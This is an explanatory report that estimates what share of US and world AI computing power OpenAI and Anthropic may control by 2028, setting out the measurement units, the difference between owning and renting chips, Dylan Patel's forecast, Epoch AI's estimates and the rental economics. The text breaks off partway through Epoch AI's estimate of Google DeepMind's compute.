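# How much United States AI computing power a few frontier labs will control by 2028

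## What AI compute is, how it is counted, and what it means to control it

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. A handful of large companies, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, own most of these chips. Frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, use a growing part of them, and two of those labs, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), own hardly any of the chips they use. Analysts disagree about how large a share of American AI compute a few such labs will control by the end of 2028. Some of that disagreement is about the future, but much of it arises because published figures use different units, totals and definitions of control. Nearly all of these figures are also global, so the American portion has to be worked out separately.

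### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Running it means multiplying those parameters by numbers that represent the user's request, billions of times for each word of the answer. AI chips do many of these multiplications at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, but Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs one named Trainium.

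Training produces a model. The chips run the model over enormous quantities of text and adjust its parameters after each batch. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform them, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Labs also run many smaller experiments to find out what is worth training. These are less visible than the final training runs but used more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The rest of the compute goes to inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do work.

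Labs differ a good deal in how they divide their chips among these uses. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. At Anthropic, serving customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which bases its calculation on the prospectus for the company's share sale. Both labs say they could sell more if they had more chips. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), points out that the company's revenue and compute each roughly tripled every year from 2023 to 2025. She has an interest in arguing that compute drives revenue, since OpenAI needs investors to pay for more compute, and the fact that both grew together does not show which drives the other.

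The chips sit in racks inside data centres. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Packing the chips this tightly lets them exchange results quickly, but it also means they need liquid cooling. Most of what outsiders know about the size of these sites comes from their power supply and cooling equipment.

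### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Electric power is the rougher of the two common measures. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a one-gigawatt fleet is a set of data centres that can draw that much at full load. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Power is a convenient measure because it can be estimated from permits and satellite pictures of cooling units, even where nobody discloses the chips.

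A site's "power" can mean more than one thing. IT power is the most that the chips, servers and network equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 20 to 50% higher than IT power. One company can therefore accurately report 1.4 GW for a site that another would report as 1 GW. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because chips are sometimes idle or under maintenance.

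The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures computing capacity directly. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second in an 8-bit number format common in training. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by that figure, so a Google TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast, counts as about 2.3 H100e. How close a real job comes to these data-sheet maximums depends on memory, networking and software, and the count does not measure how busy the chips are.

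To get from gigawatts to H100e one has to know, or guess, which chips are drawing the power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this for OpenAI, the only frontier lab to have published its power capacity year by year. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia hardware, so the method assumes that its fleet mirrors what Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. At the end of 2025 that meant about 1.48 chips of the older Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs, for every chip of the newer Blackwell generation. With its portion of the server and network equipment, a Hopper chip needs 1,453 watts and counts as 1 H100e. A Blackwell GB200 needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53. The conversion then takes four steps:

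1. A set of 1.48 Hopper chips and one Blackwell chip draws 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090, or about 4,240 watts.
2. The same set supplies 1.48 + 2.53, or 4.01 H100e.
3. Dividing 1.9 billion watts by 4,240 gives about 448,000 such sets.
4. Multiplying 448,000 by 4.01 gives about 1.8 million H100e.

Epoch AI's full model, which also includes OpenAI's even older A100 chips and varies each uncertain input, gives a median of 1.74 million H100e, or roughly 0.9 million per gigawatt, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI sees a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI was quoting facility power, which accounts for much of the risk that the true figure is lower. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the rental price of a chip-hour, gives 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring because the bill and the gigawatts are separate evidence. The two methods differ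 more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

The figure of 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt describes OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A GB200 draws 44% more power than an H100 but performs 153% more operations, so a gigawatt of H100s supplies about 0.69 million H100e and a gigawatt of GB200s about 1.2 million. As OpenAI added newer chips, its ratio rose from roughly 0.5 million per gigawatt at the end of 2023 to 0.64 million a year later and 0.92 million at the end of 2025. The 2023 figure is uncertain because OpenAI rounded its power to 0.2 GW. Applying the 2025 ratio to a fleet of later chips would underestimate its computing power.

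Differences between chip designers have the same effect. Amazon's Trainium2 yields only about 0.75 million H100e per gigawatt. The largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI knows of is Amazon's 1,037-megawatt site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on Trainium. Two sites with Nvidia chips have more computing capacity but use less power: SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.11 million H100e on 946 megawatts, and Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, with 1.02 million H100e on 824 megawatts.

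### Chips sold and chips in operation

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but fewer were running. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The servers then go to a data centre, where technicians install and test them.

Nobody publishes the number of chips in operation, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it from past sales, assuming a delay between sale and operation. With a delay of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a delay of two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million. Three months makes this much difference because the stock tripled during 2025, and a fifth of all the compute sold by the end of that year was sold in the last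 quarter.

There is little evidence on the true delay. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year, which favours the shorter assumption. But these figures count from when the hardware arrives, so they exclude the time it spends with the assembler. Overheating racks also delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. Epoch AI uses one quarter as its reference case, which seems reasonable for the end of 2025, after the overheating problems had passed, though it is hard to generalise from a single company's experience. Applying the same delay to every chip is also a simplification. If some chips are installed at once while others spend a year in storage, the method will undercount a fast-growing fleet.

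A lab's share depends on which total is used. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 9% of the chips sold, 11% of 16 million and 15% of 12 million. The 9% figure is a mismatch because it compares chips in use with chips sold, some of which may still be in a warehouse.

### Owning, renting and deciding

Saying that a company controls compute can mean that it owns the chips, has a contract to use them, or decides what runs on them. These three definitions would cover the same chips at a lab that built its own data centres and kept them to itself, but they don't at Anthropic.

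Other companies own nearly all of the chips Anthropic uses. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, which it reportedly built for Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from SpaceX. SpaceX had acquired xAI, so it also runs a competing lab. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company when it estimates who owns the world's chips, but counts the ones Anthropic rents as Anthropic's when it estimates who uses them. Both figures are valid, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge how much compute Anthropic owns or uses.

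Some of the contracts are harder to leave than others. Anthropic must pay Amazon until April 2036 and Google until July 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity (known as take-or-pay), and it can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Either side can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in January and March 2027, Tom's Hardware reports from the prospectus. A year-end total counts a SpaceX chip the same as an Amazon chip, even though SpaceX could take its chip back about three months later.

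Some arrangements fall between renting and owning. Anthropic has five-year equipment leases for TPUs with Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them. It is also developing Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the property, power and day-to-day operation while Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which cites Fortune. Such a lease gives a lab more control over particular machines than an ordinary cloud contract does, but someone else still owns them.

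Anthropic mostly decides what runs on the computing capacity it rents. Its prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move chips from answering customers to training its next model. The exception is the chips that run Claude when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it through their own cloud services, which Anthropic may be unable to reassign to research. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and includes them in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them and books the revenue.

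By contrast, Epoch AI does not count the compute Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models toward OpenAI's total. Microsoft bore the cost of the chips, and OpenAI recorded only a 20% share of the revenue, a share that ended after the two renegotiated in April 2026. Including this compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter. Two labs whose models do the same work on a cloud company's chips can therefore have different totals because their accountants follow different rules.

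Anthropic treats its reliance on compute it does not own as a risk. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers, and notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors and distributors while also developing competing models. Companies list risks freely in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier plans to act this way.

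Anthropic rents its compute from other companies, while labs inside larger companies get theirs from a parent that also has other uses for it. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, which limits what is available to Google DeepMind. Meta uses much of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements on its social networks, and outsiders can only estimate how much goes to its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. SpaceX's lab, SpaceXAI, gives up chips whenever SpaceX finds a customer to rent them. The table shows which companies supplied each lab with compute in 2026, based on Epoch AI's research and, for Anthropic, also on Tom's Hardware.

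| Lab | Main owners of the chips it uses | Other suppliers | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Amazon, Google | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX | Microsoft, CoreWeave; leases through Broadcom | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | Google (parent) | Google has agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026 | TPU, Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta (parent) | CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius | Nvidia, AMD |
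| SpaceXAI | SpaceX (parent) | Oracle, at least in 2024 | Nvidia |

Google appears in four of the five rows, as owner, landlord or prospective tenant. The supplier of a given building is often harder to identify than the table suggests, because labs and cloud companies tend to keep the arrangements for particular sites secret.

### A share of what?

After deciding what a lab controls, an analyst must choose a total to divide it by. The installed base is all the AI compute in operation on a given date. Incremental compute is the amount the world adds in one year. Usable compute is the installed base measured in operations per second, so a new chip counts for more than an old one that draws the same power.

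People easily switch between these totals when they talk. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells industry data, first discusses the labs' share of the compute coming online in 2026 and a few minutes later refers to "usable flops" (a flop is one arithmetic operation). The episode's title refers to "the world's compute" without qualification.

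Suppose the world begins a year with 10 GW of AI data centres, and two labs use 2 GW of them. During the year the world adds another 10 GW, and the two labs take 5 GW of that. The new chips do three times as much work per watt as the old ones, and all the old chips stay in use.

| | World | Two labs | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental compute (GW added in the year) | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Installed base at year's end (GW) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
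| Usable compute at year's end (one old gigawatt = 1) | 40 | 17 | 42.5% |

A headline could accurately give any of these percentages. The labs' share of usable compute always falls between their share of the old chips, here 20%, and their share of the new ones, and it gets closer to the second as the new chips get better. Patel credits the newest chips with three to five times the performance per watt of their predecessors. The data-sheet figures for the GB200 and the H100 give a factor of only about 1.8, which would lower the last share in the table to 39%. The two comparisons involve different chips, and performance on real work can improve faster than peak speed, so the larger multiple may be right for some uses. A count in H100e, however, is based on peak speed.

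If the labs were taking a smaller share of new chips than they held of old ones, the order would reverse and the incremental share would be the lowest of the three. Epoch AI states its shares in H100e of operating chips, so they are shares of usable compute. They can be compared with Patel's "usable flops", with some allowance for the different multiples, but a share of one year's new gigawatts must first be converted using a calculation like the one above.

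## The forecast that two labs will run most of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028

In August 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (no relation) that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028. He argues that the two labs are taking a growing share of each year's new chips, and that the world is adding chips so fast that new ones soon provide most of the total computing power. He thinks the labs can keep increasing their share because they earn more from a megawatt than almost anyone else and can pay more for it. SemiAnalysis sells industry data and gains from interest in a very large build-out, but it also tracks construction sites and contracts one by one, so his figures are worth testing properly.

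### The inputs

Patel puts OpenAI at 2 GW and Anthropic somewhat below 2 GW at the beginning of 2026, and expects both to be above 5 GW by the end of the year. An OpenAI memo gave similar figures for 2025, with OpenAI at 1.9 GW and Anthropic at 1.4 GW (3.3 GW combined), according to Tangermann in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*.

Patel expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. When his host suggested 80 GW for 2028, Patel called that the upper bound. He says the two labs are taking about 30% of the 2026 additions and, judging by contracts they have already signed, will take 40 to 50% of the 2027 additions.

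Patel's world forecast may have risen less between July and August than the reported figures suggest. In July the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported, in *SemiAnalysis創辦人揭AI產業真相*, that he expected 20, 30 and 50 GW worldwide for the same three years. But in March, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he had given 20 GW as the 2026 addition for America alone, and in August he said that 70% of new watts were going into America. If the July figures also covered only America, the world totals would be about 29, 43 and 71 GW, close to his August figures. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027 was 43 GW for a time. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) raised it to 50 GW in October.

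Patel gives no world total for the start of 2026, but it can be estimated from the chip counts. At OpenAI's ratio of 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt, the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 come to 18 GW, and the 20 million sold by then come to 22 GW. The calculation below uses 20 GW. The true figure could be higher if other fleets are older than OpenAI's, though the starting total soon makes very little difference.

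### The forecast year by year

The only missing input is the labs' share of the 2028 additions. Their share rises from 30% in 2026 to 45% in 2027, using the middle of Patel's range, and another 15-point increase would bring it to 60% in 2028.

| Year | World additions (GW) | Labs' share of additions | World total at year's end (GW) | Two labs at year's end (GW) | Labs' share in watts | Labs' share, newer chips weighted |
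|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | 20 | 3.3 | 17% | 17% |
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 50 | 12.3 | 25% | 28% |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 100 | 34.8 | 35% | 39% |
| 2028 | 70 | 60% | 170 | 76.8 | 45% | 50% |

In the last column, a gigawatt from before 2026 counts as 1 unit, a gigawatt added in 2026 as 3, in 2027 as 4 and in 2028 as 5. These weights spread Patel's multiple of three to five over the three years. On this count, the world has 20 + 90 + 200 + 350 = 660 units at the end of 2028, and the labs have 3.3 + 27 + 90 + 210, or about 330.

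If the trend continues, the two labs will end 2028 with almost exactly half of the world's usable compute and somewhat less than half of the watts. That would be a very large increase from a sixth three years earlier, but it is not clearly "most", and a small change in any input could move the result above or below half.

### What "most" depends on

On the podcast, Patel reasons that the labs will be taking half of all new compute by December 2027, that this half will perform better than everything installed before it, and that the better performance will further multiply their share. The last step is weaker than it sounds, because everyone else's new chips are better too and raise the world's total along with the labs'.

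The labs' share of usable compute always lies between their share of the old chips and their share of the new ones. If they take half of the 2028 additions, and took no more than half in any earlier year, they cannot hold more than half of the total, however good the new chips are. To hold a majority, they would therefore have to take well over half of what the world adds in 2028.

The size of the excess depends on the weights given to each year's chips. The next table keeps Patel's figures up to the end of 2027 and varies the share of 2028 additions. One set of weights assumes that energy efficiency grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured in AI supercomputers, as cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Another assumes that it triples every two years, which gives weights of 3, 5.2 and 9 for the chips of 2026, 2027 and 2028.

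| Labs' share of 2028 additions | In watts | Gain of 1.34 times a year | Weights of 3, 4 and 5 | Weights of 3, 5.2 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| 60% | 45% | 49% | 50% | 53% |
| 70% | 49% | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| 80% | 53% | 60% | 61% | 65% |
| Share of additions needed for half of the total | 72% | 61% | 60% | 56% |

Replacing the cautious 1.34 with Patel's multiples moves the threshold by only about a percentage point, because the threshold depends on how much better the chips of 2028 are than those of 2026 and 2027, which is roughly the same under both sets of weights. SemiAnalysis has also reported that Blackwell chips produce 30 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier, a comparison that includes better software as well as better hardware. Gains on that scale every year would push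 the threshold down towards 50% but never below it.

Changing the other inputs doesn't move the threshold far either. Under the middle weights, the labs need 63% of the 2028 additions if they take 40% of the 2027 additions, and 57% if they take 50%. If world growth is slower, at 20, 30 and 50 GW, and the labs take the same percentages, the threshold stays at 60%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the labs' share of the 2028 additions. Patel offers a trend to support his estimate of that share, but admits he has some doubts.

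Later in the same interview, the host says that Patel's figures add up to more than 200 GW by the end of 2028, and Patel agrees. But the yearly additions of 30, 50 and 70 GW total 150 GW, so the world would have needed more than 50 GW of AI compute at the start of 2026, over twice what the chip counts suggest. The larger total may include ordinary data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe 50 GW as roughly all the data centre capacity built worldwide by the end of 2024, most of which was never meant for AI. If the yearly additions also include some ordinary data centres, the world is adding less AI compute than the table assumes, and the labs' share of it is higher.

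A more serious problem is that the gigawatt figures in the table are far above what either lab has said it plans. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) reports an October 2026 projection by the construction newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic would have 5 GW at the end of 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. OpenAI would then need about 25 GW for the two labs to reach 35 GW in 2027, and about 62 GW for them to reach 77 GW in 2028. OpenAI's spring memo set a target of 30 GW by 2030. Even if OpenAI met that target two years early, the two labs would have about 45 GW at the end of 2028, or just over a quarter of 170 GW.

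These plans are probably too low by now. The OpenAI memo put Anthropic at only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, so the outlook for Anthropic rose by about a quarter within months, and Patel may know of unannounced contracts. Labs can also rent finished capacity at short notice, which a newsletter that follows construction sites would miss. But these factors seem unlikely to explain a gap of 30 GW. Patel's forecast requires either a very large increase in contracts during 2027 or that OpenAI has already signed for several times the capacity it has disclosed.

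### Why a lab can outbid its rivals

Patel expects such an increase because a leading lab can earn more from compute than the compute costs. He estimates that a megawatt normally costs $10 to 15 million a year, and says Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. By contrast, OpenAI was losing money on each request when it ran GPT-4 on Hopper chips.

Suppose a lab rents 1,000 megawatts of computing power at $13 million per megawatt a year, or $13 billion in total. It uses 400 megawatts to serve customers and 600 for research and training, the split Patel attributes to the labs. If customers pay $50 million per megawatt, the lab takes in $20 billion. That covers the rent on all the chips, including those used for research and training, and leaves $7 billion before salaries and other costs. The lab can use this surplus to rent about 540 more megawatts. If those chips help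 it train a better model, customers will pay more per megawatt, and the lab can bid even more the next time it rents chips.

Patel points out that almost anyone can rent a rack of chips, download an open-weight model such as the Chinese Kimi and earn a little more than the rent. A company without a leading model can make money this way at today's prices, but it has to stop renting once rents rise much above $15 million, while a leading lab can keep bidding.

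Higher compute rents may even make the best models more competitive. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* applies the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper. Suppose a task takes $2 of compute on either of two models, and the developer of the better one adds a $2 markup while the other adds $1. The better model costs $4 against $3, or a third more. If the compute rises to $4, the prices become $6 and $5, and the better model costs only a fifth more. The better model may also need fewer tokens to finish the task, which saves more money when tokens are expensive.

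Dwarkesh Patel thinks high prices will increase the supply of chips more slowly than they would in most markets. He breaks the yearly threefold growth in computing capacity into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from AI taking advanced production capacity from phones and other devices. AI already uses about 60% of the output of one of the most advanced manufacturing processes and should reach 86% by the end of 2027, leaving little more to take. Without the third factor, capacity would grow only about 1.7-fold a year, and the labs would compete for a much tighter supply.

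### Does a megawatt really earn $50 million?

The figure of $50 million per megawatt cannot describe Anthropic as a whole. Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, according to Parekh. At $50 million per megawatt, earning that much would take only 1,300 megawatts, less than Anthropic already had at the end of 2025.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That is about $1.80 of revenue for every dollar of compute. If a megawatt costs $10 to 15 million a year, Anthropic took in about $18 to 27 million a year from each. The ratio improved to slightly more than two to one in the second quarter, for which Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026)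 reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion.

But $50 million looks too low for the chips that serve customers. At most 27% of the half-year's compute bill went to serving customers, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least $6.70. At the same rental prices, this comes to between $67 million and $100 million per megawatt. Analysts who looked at a planned site in Louisiana got a similar result. They expect its 245 megawatts of usable compute to bring in about $1.3 billion a month if all of it serves customers. That is $64 million per megawatt a year, compared with a rent of about $10 million.

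Patel's colleagues Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) give a higher estimate in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, where they calculate that both labs could earn over $100 million per megawatt on Nvidia's GB300 chips. They used records of real programming sessions to simulate how many tokens a frontier model would produce on these chips, then multiplied the tokens by the labs' list prices. For costs, they assumed a rent of $3 per chip-hour, or about $12 million per megawatt a year. The earnings estimate assumes that the cluster is fully busy and every customer pays the list price, so actual earnings will be lower, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that the estimate is not absurd.

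A lab that is turning customers away will pay up to $50 million, or even $100 million, for one more megawatt, because it can use all of that megawatt to serve them. It can afford much less on average, because it uses most of its chips for research. If a lab uses 40% of its capacity to serve customers and earns $50 million from each of those megawatts, it earns $20 million per megawatt overall, and its average rent has to stay below that unless investors make up the difference. To pay an average of $25 million, it would need to earn $62.5 million from each megawatt that serves customers.

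Patel also expects the labs to give customers a smaller share of their compute over time, since he thinks they will value research more. This would lower their average revenue per megawatt just as they were trying to buy most of the market. He expects revenue from the chips still serving customers to rise fast enough to make up for this, bringing the company-wide average to perhaps $70 or 80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027. His later forecast makes this doubtful. In October he expected the two labs' combined revenue to reach $600 to 700 billion by December 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *美明年AI支出將達GDP的5% SemiAnalysis預測金額逼近2兆美元*, a Taiwanese newspaper report on another podcast. Over the 35 GW in the table, that is only $17 to 20 million per megawatt. Part of the gap is because newly arrived chips haven't had time to earn much, but that doesn't explain a factor of four. Either the labs will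 have much less than 35 GW or each megawatt will earn much less than Patel said in August.

### What SpaceX charges

SpaceX's deals are the best evidence that labs will pay far above the normal price. The company's first deal with Anthropic was for $1.25 billion a month, mainly for the Colossus 1 site of just over 300 megawatts, or nearly $50 million per megawatt a year. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. If each chip needs 2,090 watts, as a GB200 does, the chips draw about 230 megawatts, and Google is paying about $48 million per megawatt a year.

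Estimates of what Anthropic pays differ, perhaps because the deal soon expanded to other chips. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026), in *Meta Compute*, calculate that Anthropic pays three times, and Google four times, what SpaceX's competitors charge per megawatt. Patel gives a range of $25 to 40 million for the two deals. Even the lowest of these figures is well above $15 million. SpaceX's finance chief says that such contracts earn back the cost of the data centres in less than a year, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*.

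Anthropic has since agreed to buy more capacity from SpaceX. Its payments will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's annual revenue at the July rate. Anthropic also buys expensive compute from other suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found in the prospectus that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in a single quarter on short-term compute, which costs more than its long-term contracts.

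These prices are for an unusual product, though. SpaceX sells large amounts of finished capacity within months, on contracts that either side can soon end. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX and Meta are rich enough to build first and look for a customer afterwards, but most suppliers are not. A smaller cloud company needs a customer to sign for several years before any bank will lend it the money to build, which lets the customer demand a lower price. Patel therefore expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

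Rising rents help the labs more than they hurt them. Most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year contracts, so a rise in rents mainly affects the capacity it adds, and the chips it has already rented become more profitable as its models improve. Patel made this point in March, when he said that Anthropic had been too cautious and would have to pay more for compute at the last minute. The SpaceX deals fit that description, so they show how badly Anthropic needed chips in 2026 but are poor evidence of what 70 GW would cost in 2028.

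The Google deal also suggests that the two labs could be outbid. Google, which runs its own frontier lab and designs its own chips, pays the highest price per megawatt in SpaceX's contracts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues name Microsoft as another strong bidder. Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so it can earn as much per megawatt as OpenAI does without paying to train anything. It rents much of its capacity to OpenAI for about $14 million per megawatt and could earn several times that by keeping new capacity for itself. Ontiveros and colleagues expect Microsoft to become SpaceX's largest customer. If they are right, much of the capacity that Patel's argument assigns to the two labs would go to Microsoft, and under Epoch AI's rules it would not count as OpenAI's, even though Microsoft sells OpenAI's models.

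### How far Patel himself would go

Patel is more cautious about 2028 than the episode's title suggests. His host notes that each lab has been roughly tripling its compute every year. Starting from 2 GW at the beginning of 2026, each would have 6 GW at the end of that year, 18 GW at the end of 2027 and 54 GW at the end of 2028, for a combined total of more than 100 GW. Patel replies that this would mean taking 70 to 80% of the year's additions, and calls it "a very aggressive goal". It is more aggressive than he says, because going from a combined 36 GW to 100 GW in one year takes 64 GW, which is 80% of his upper bound of 80 GW for that year's additions and 91% of the 70 GW he expects.

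He doubts that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell so much of their capacity. If they did, he thinks the labs would have to pay $25, $30 or even $50 million per megawatt. At $25 million, 100 GW would cost $2.5 trillion a year, about four times the revenue he expects the labs to have at the end of 2027. The labs would need less than this for a majority of usable compute, since about 60% of the additions would be enough. But 77 GW would still cost $1 trillion a year at $13 million per megawatt, and Anthropic projects revenue of only $190 to $200 billion for 2028. The 2028 additions are also less certain than those for 2027, which SemiAnalysis described in November as "largely locked in".

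Patel's other reservation is that the labs may hold back their best models. They can outbid others only while customers will pay a large premium for what they sell, and in August both were withholding their best work. OpenAI had not released a model called Astra (it has since put a model of that name on sale) and had stopped training for two weeks. Anthropic was keeping back a successor to its Mythos model. When a lab delays a release for safety reasons or at a government's request, competitors, including Chinese developers whose open-weight models anyone can run, catch up with the models it does sell. Its revenue per megawatt then stalls or falls, and so does the price it can offer for the next megawatt. Patel thinks the labs could earn $100 million per megawatt and pay $50 million if nothing held them back, but he does not expect governments to leave them alone.

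## The estimate that the labs will hold a large minority

While Patel works forward from contracts and construction sites, Epoch AI starts from the compute the labs were already using at the end of 2025 and compares its growth with the world's. OpenAI and Anthropic together were then using a little under a fifth of the world's operating AI compute. If their compute keeps growing about as fast as OpenAI's did in the previous two years, and the world total keeps tripling every year, they will use 36 to 47% of it at the end of 2028. That is a large minority, and closer to Patel's result than his word "most" suggests.

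### What the five largest labs were using

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for five American labs, which it believes had more compute than any others.

| Lab | Median, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
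| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Labs rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI works from quantities such as power, spending and the parent company's chip purchases, and gives each a range of plausible values. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the Monte Carlo model that combines these ranges. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the lab's compute, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval.

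For Anthropic, the model uses a range of 1,000 to 1,900 MW for total power and 35 to 70% for the share used by Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A megawatt of Trainium2 supplies about 754 H100e, and a megawatt of Anthropic's other chips about 977. A draw of 1,200 MW and 60% Trainium2 therefore gives 1.01 million H100e, while a draw of 1,600 MW and 40% gives 1.42 million. The full model also varies the efficiency of the chips. Epoch AI chose every range, and had little evidence for some inputs, so the intervals partly reflect judgement.

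### The evidence for each lab

The estimate for OpenAI rests on the company's published power figures, and an estimate based on its cloud bill is nearly the same. The evidence on Anthropic is less direct. The 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small.

Anthropic's cloud bill implies an even lower figure, but the higher estimate is more believable. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Spending could understate Anthropic's year-end compute, because Trainium chips and TPUs cost less to rent than Nvidia's and Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year. If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's compute, it would have had 0.73 million H100e. But Amazon's site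 at New Carlisle held about 0.47 million at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held about 0.2 million. That would leave almost nothing for the many Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate because Google doesn't disclose how much it gives the lab. Epoch AI calculates it in three steps:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 69%, or 3.4 million, were running.
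2. Google's cloud business used half of them. DeepMind's models accounted for perhaps 35% of the cloud half, mostly to answer requests from business customers, and for perhaps 57% of the other half.
3. The average of 35% and 57% is 46%, and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million.

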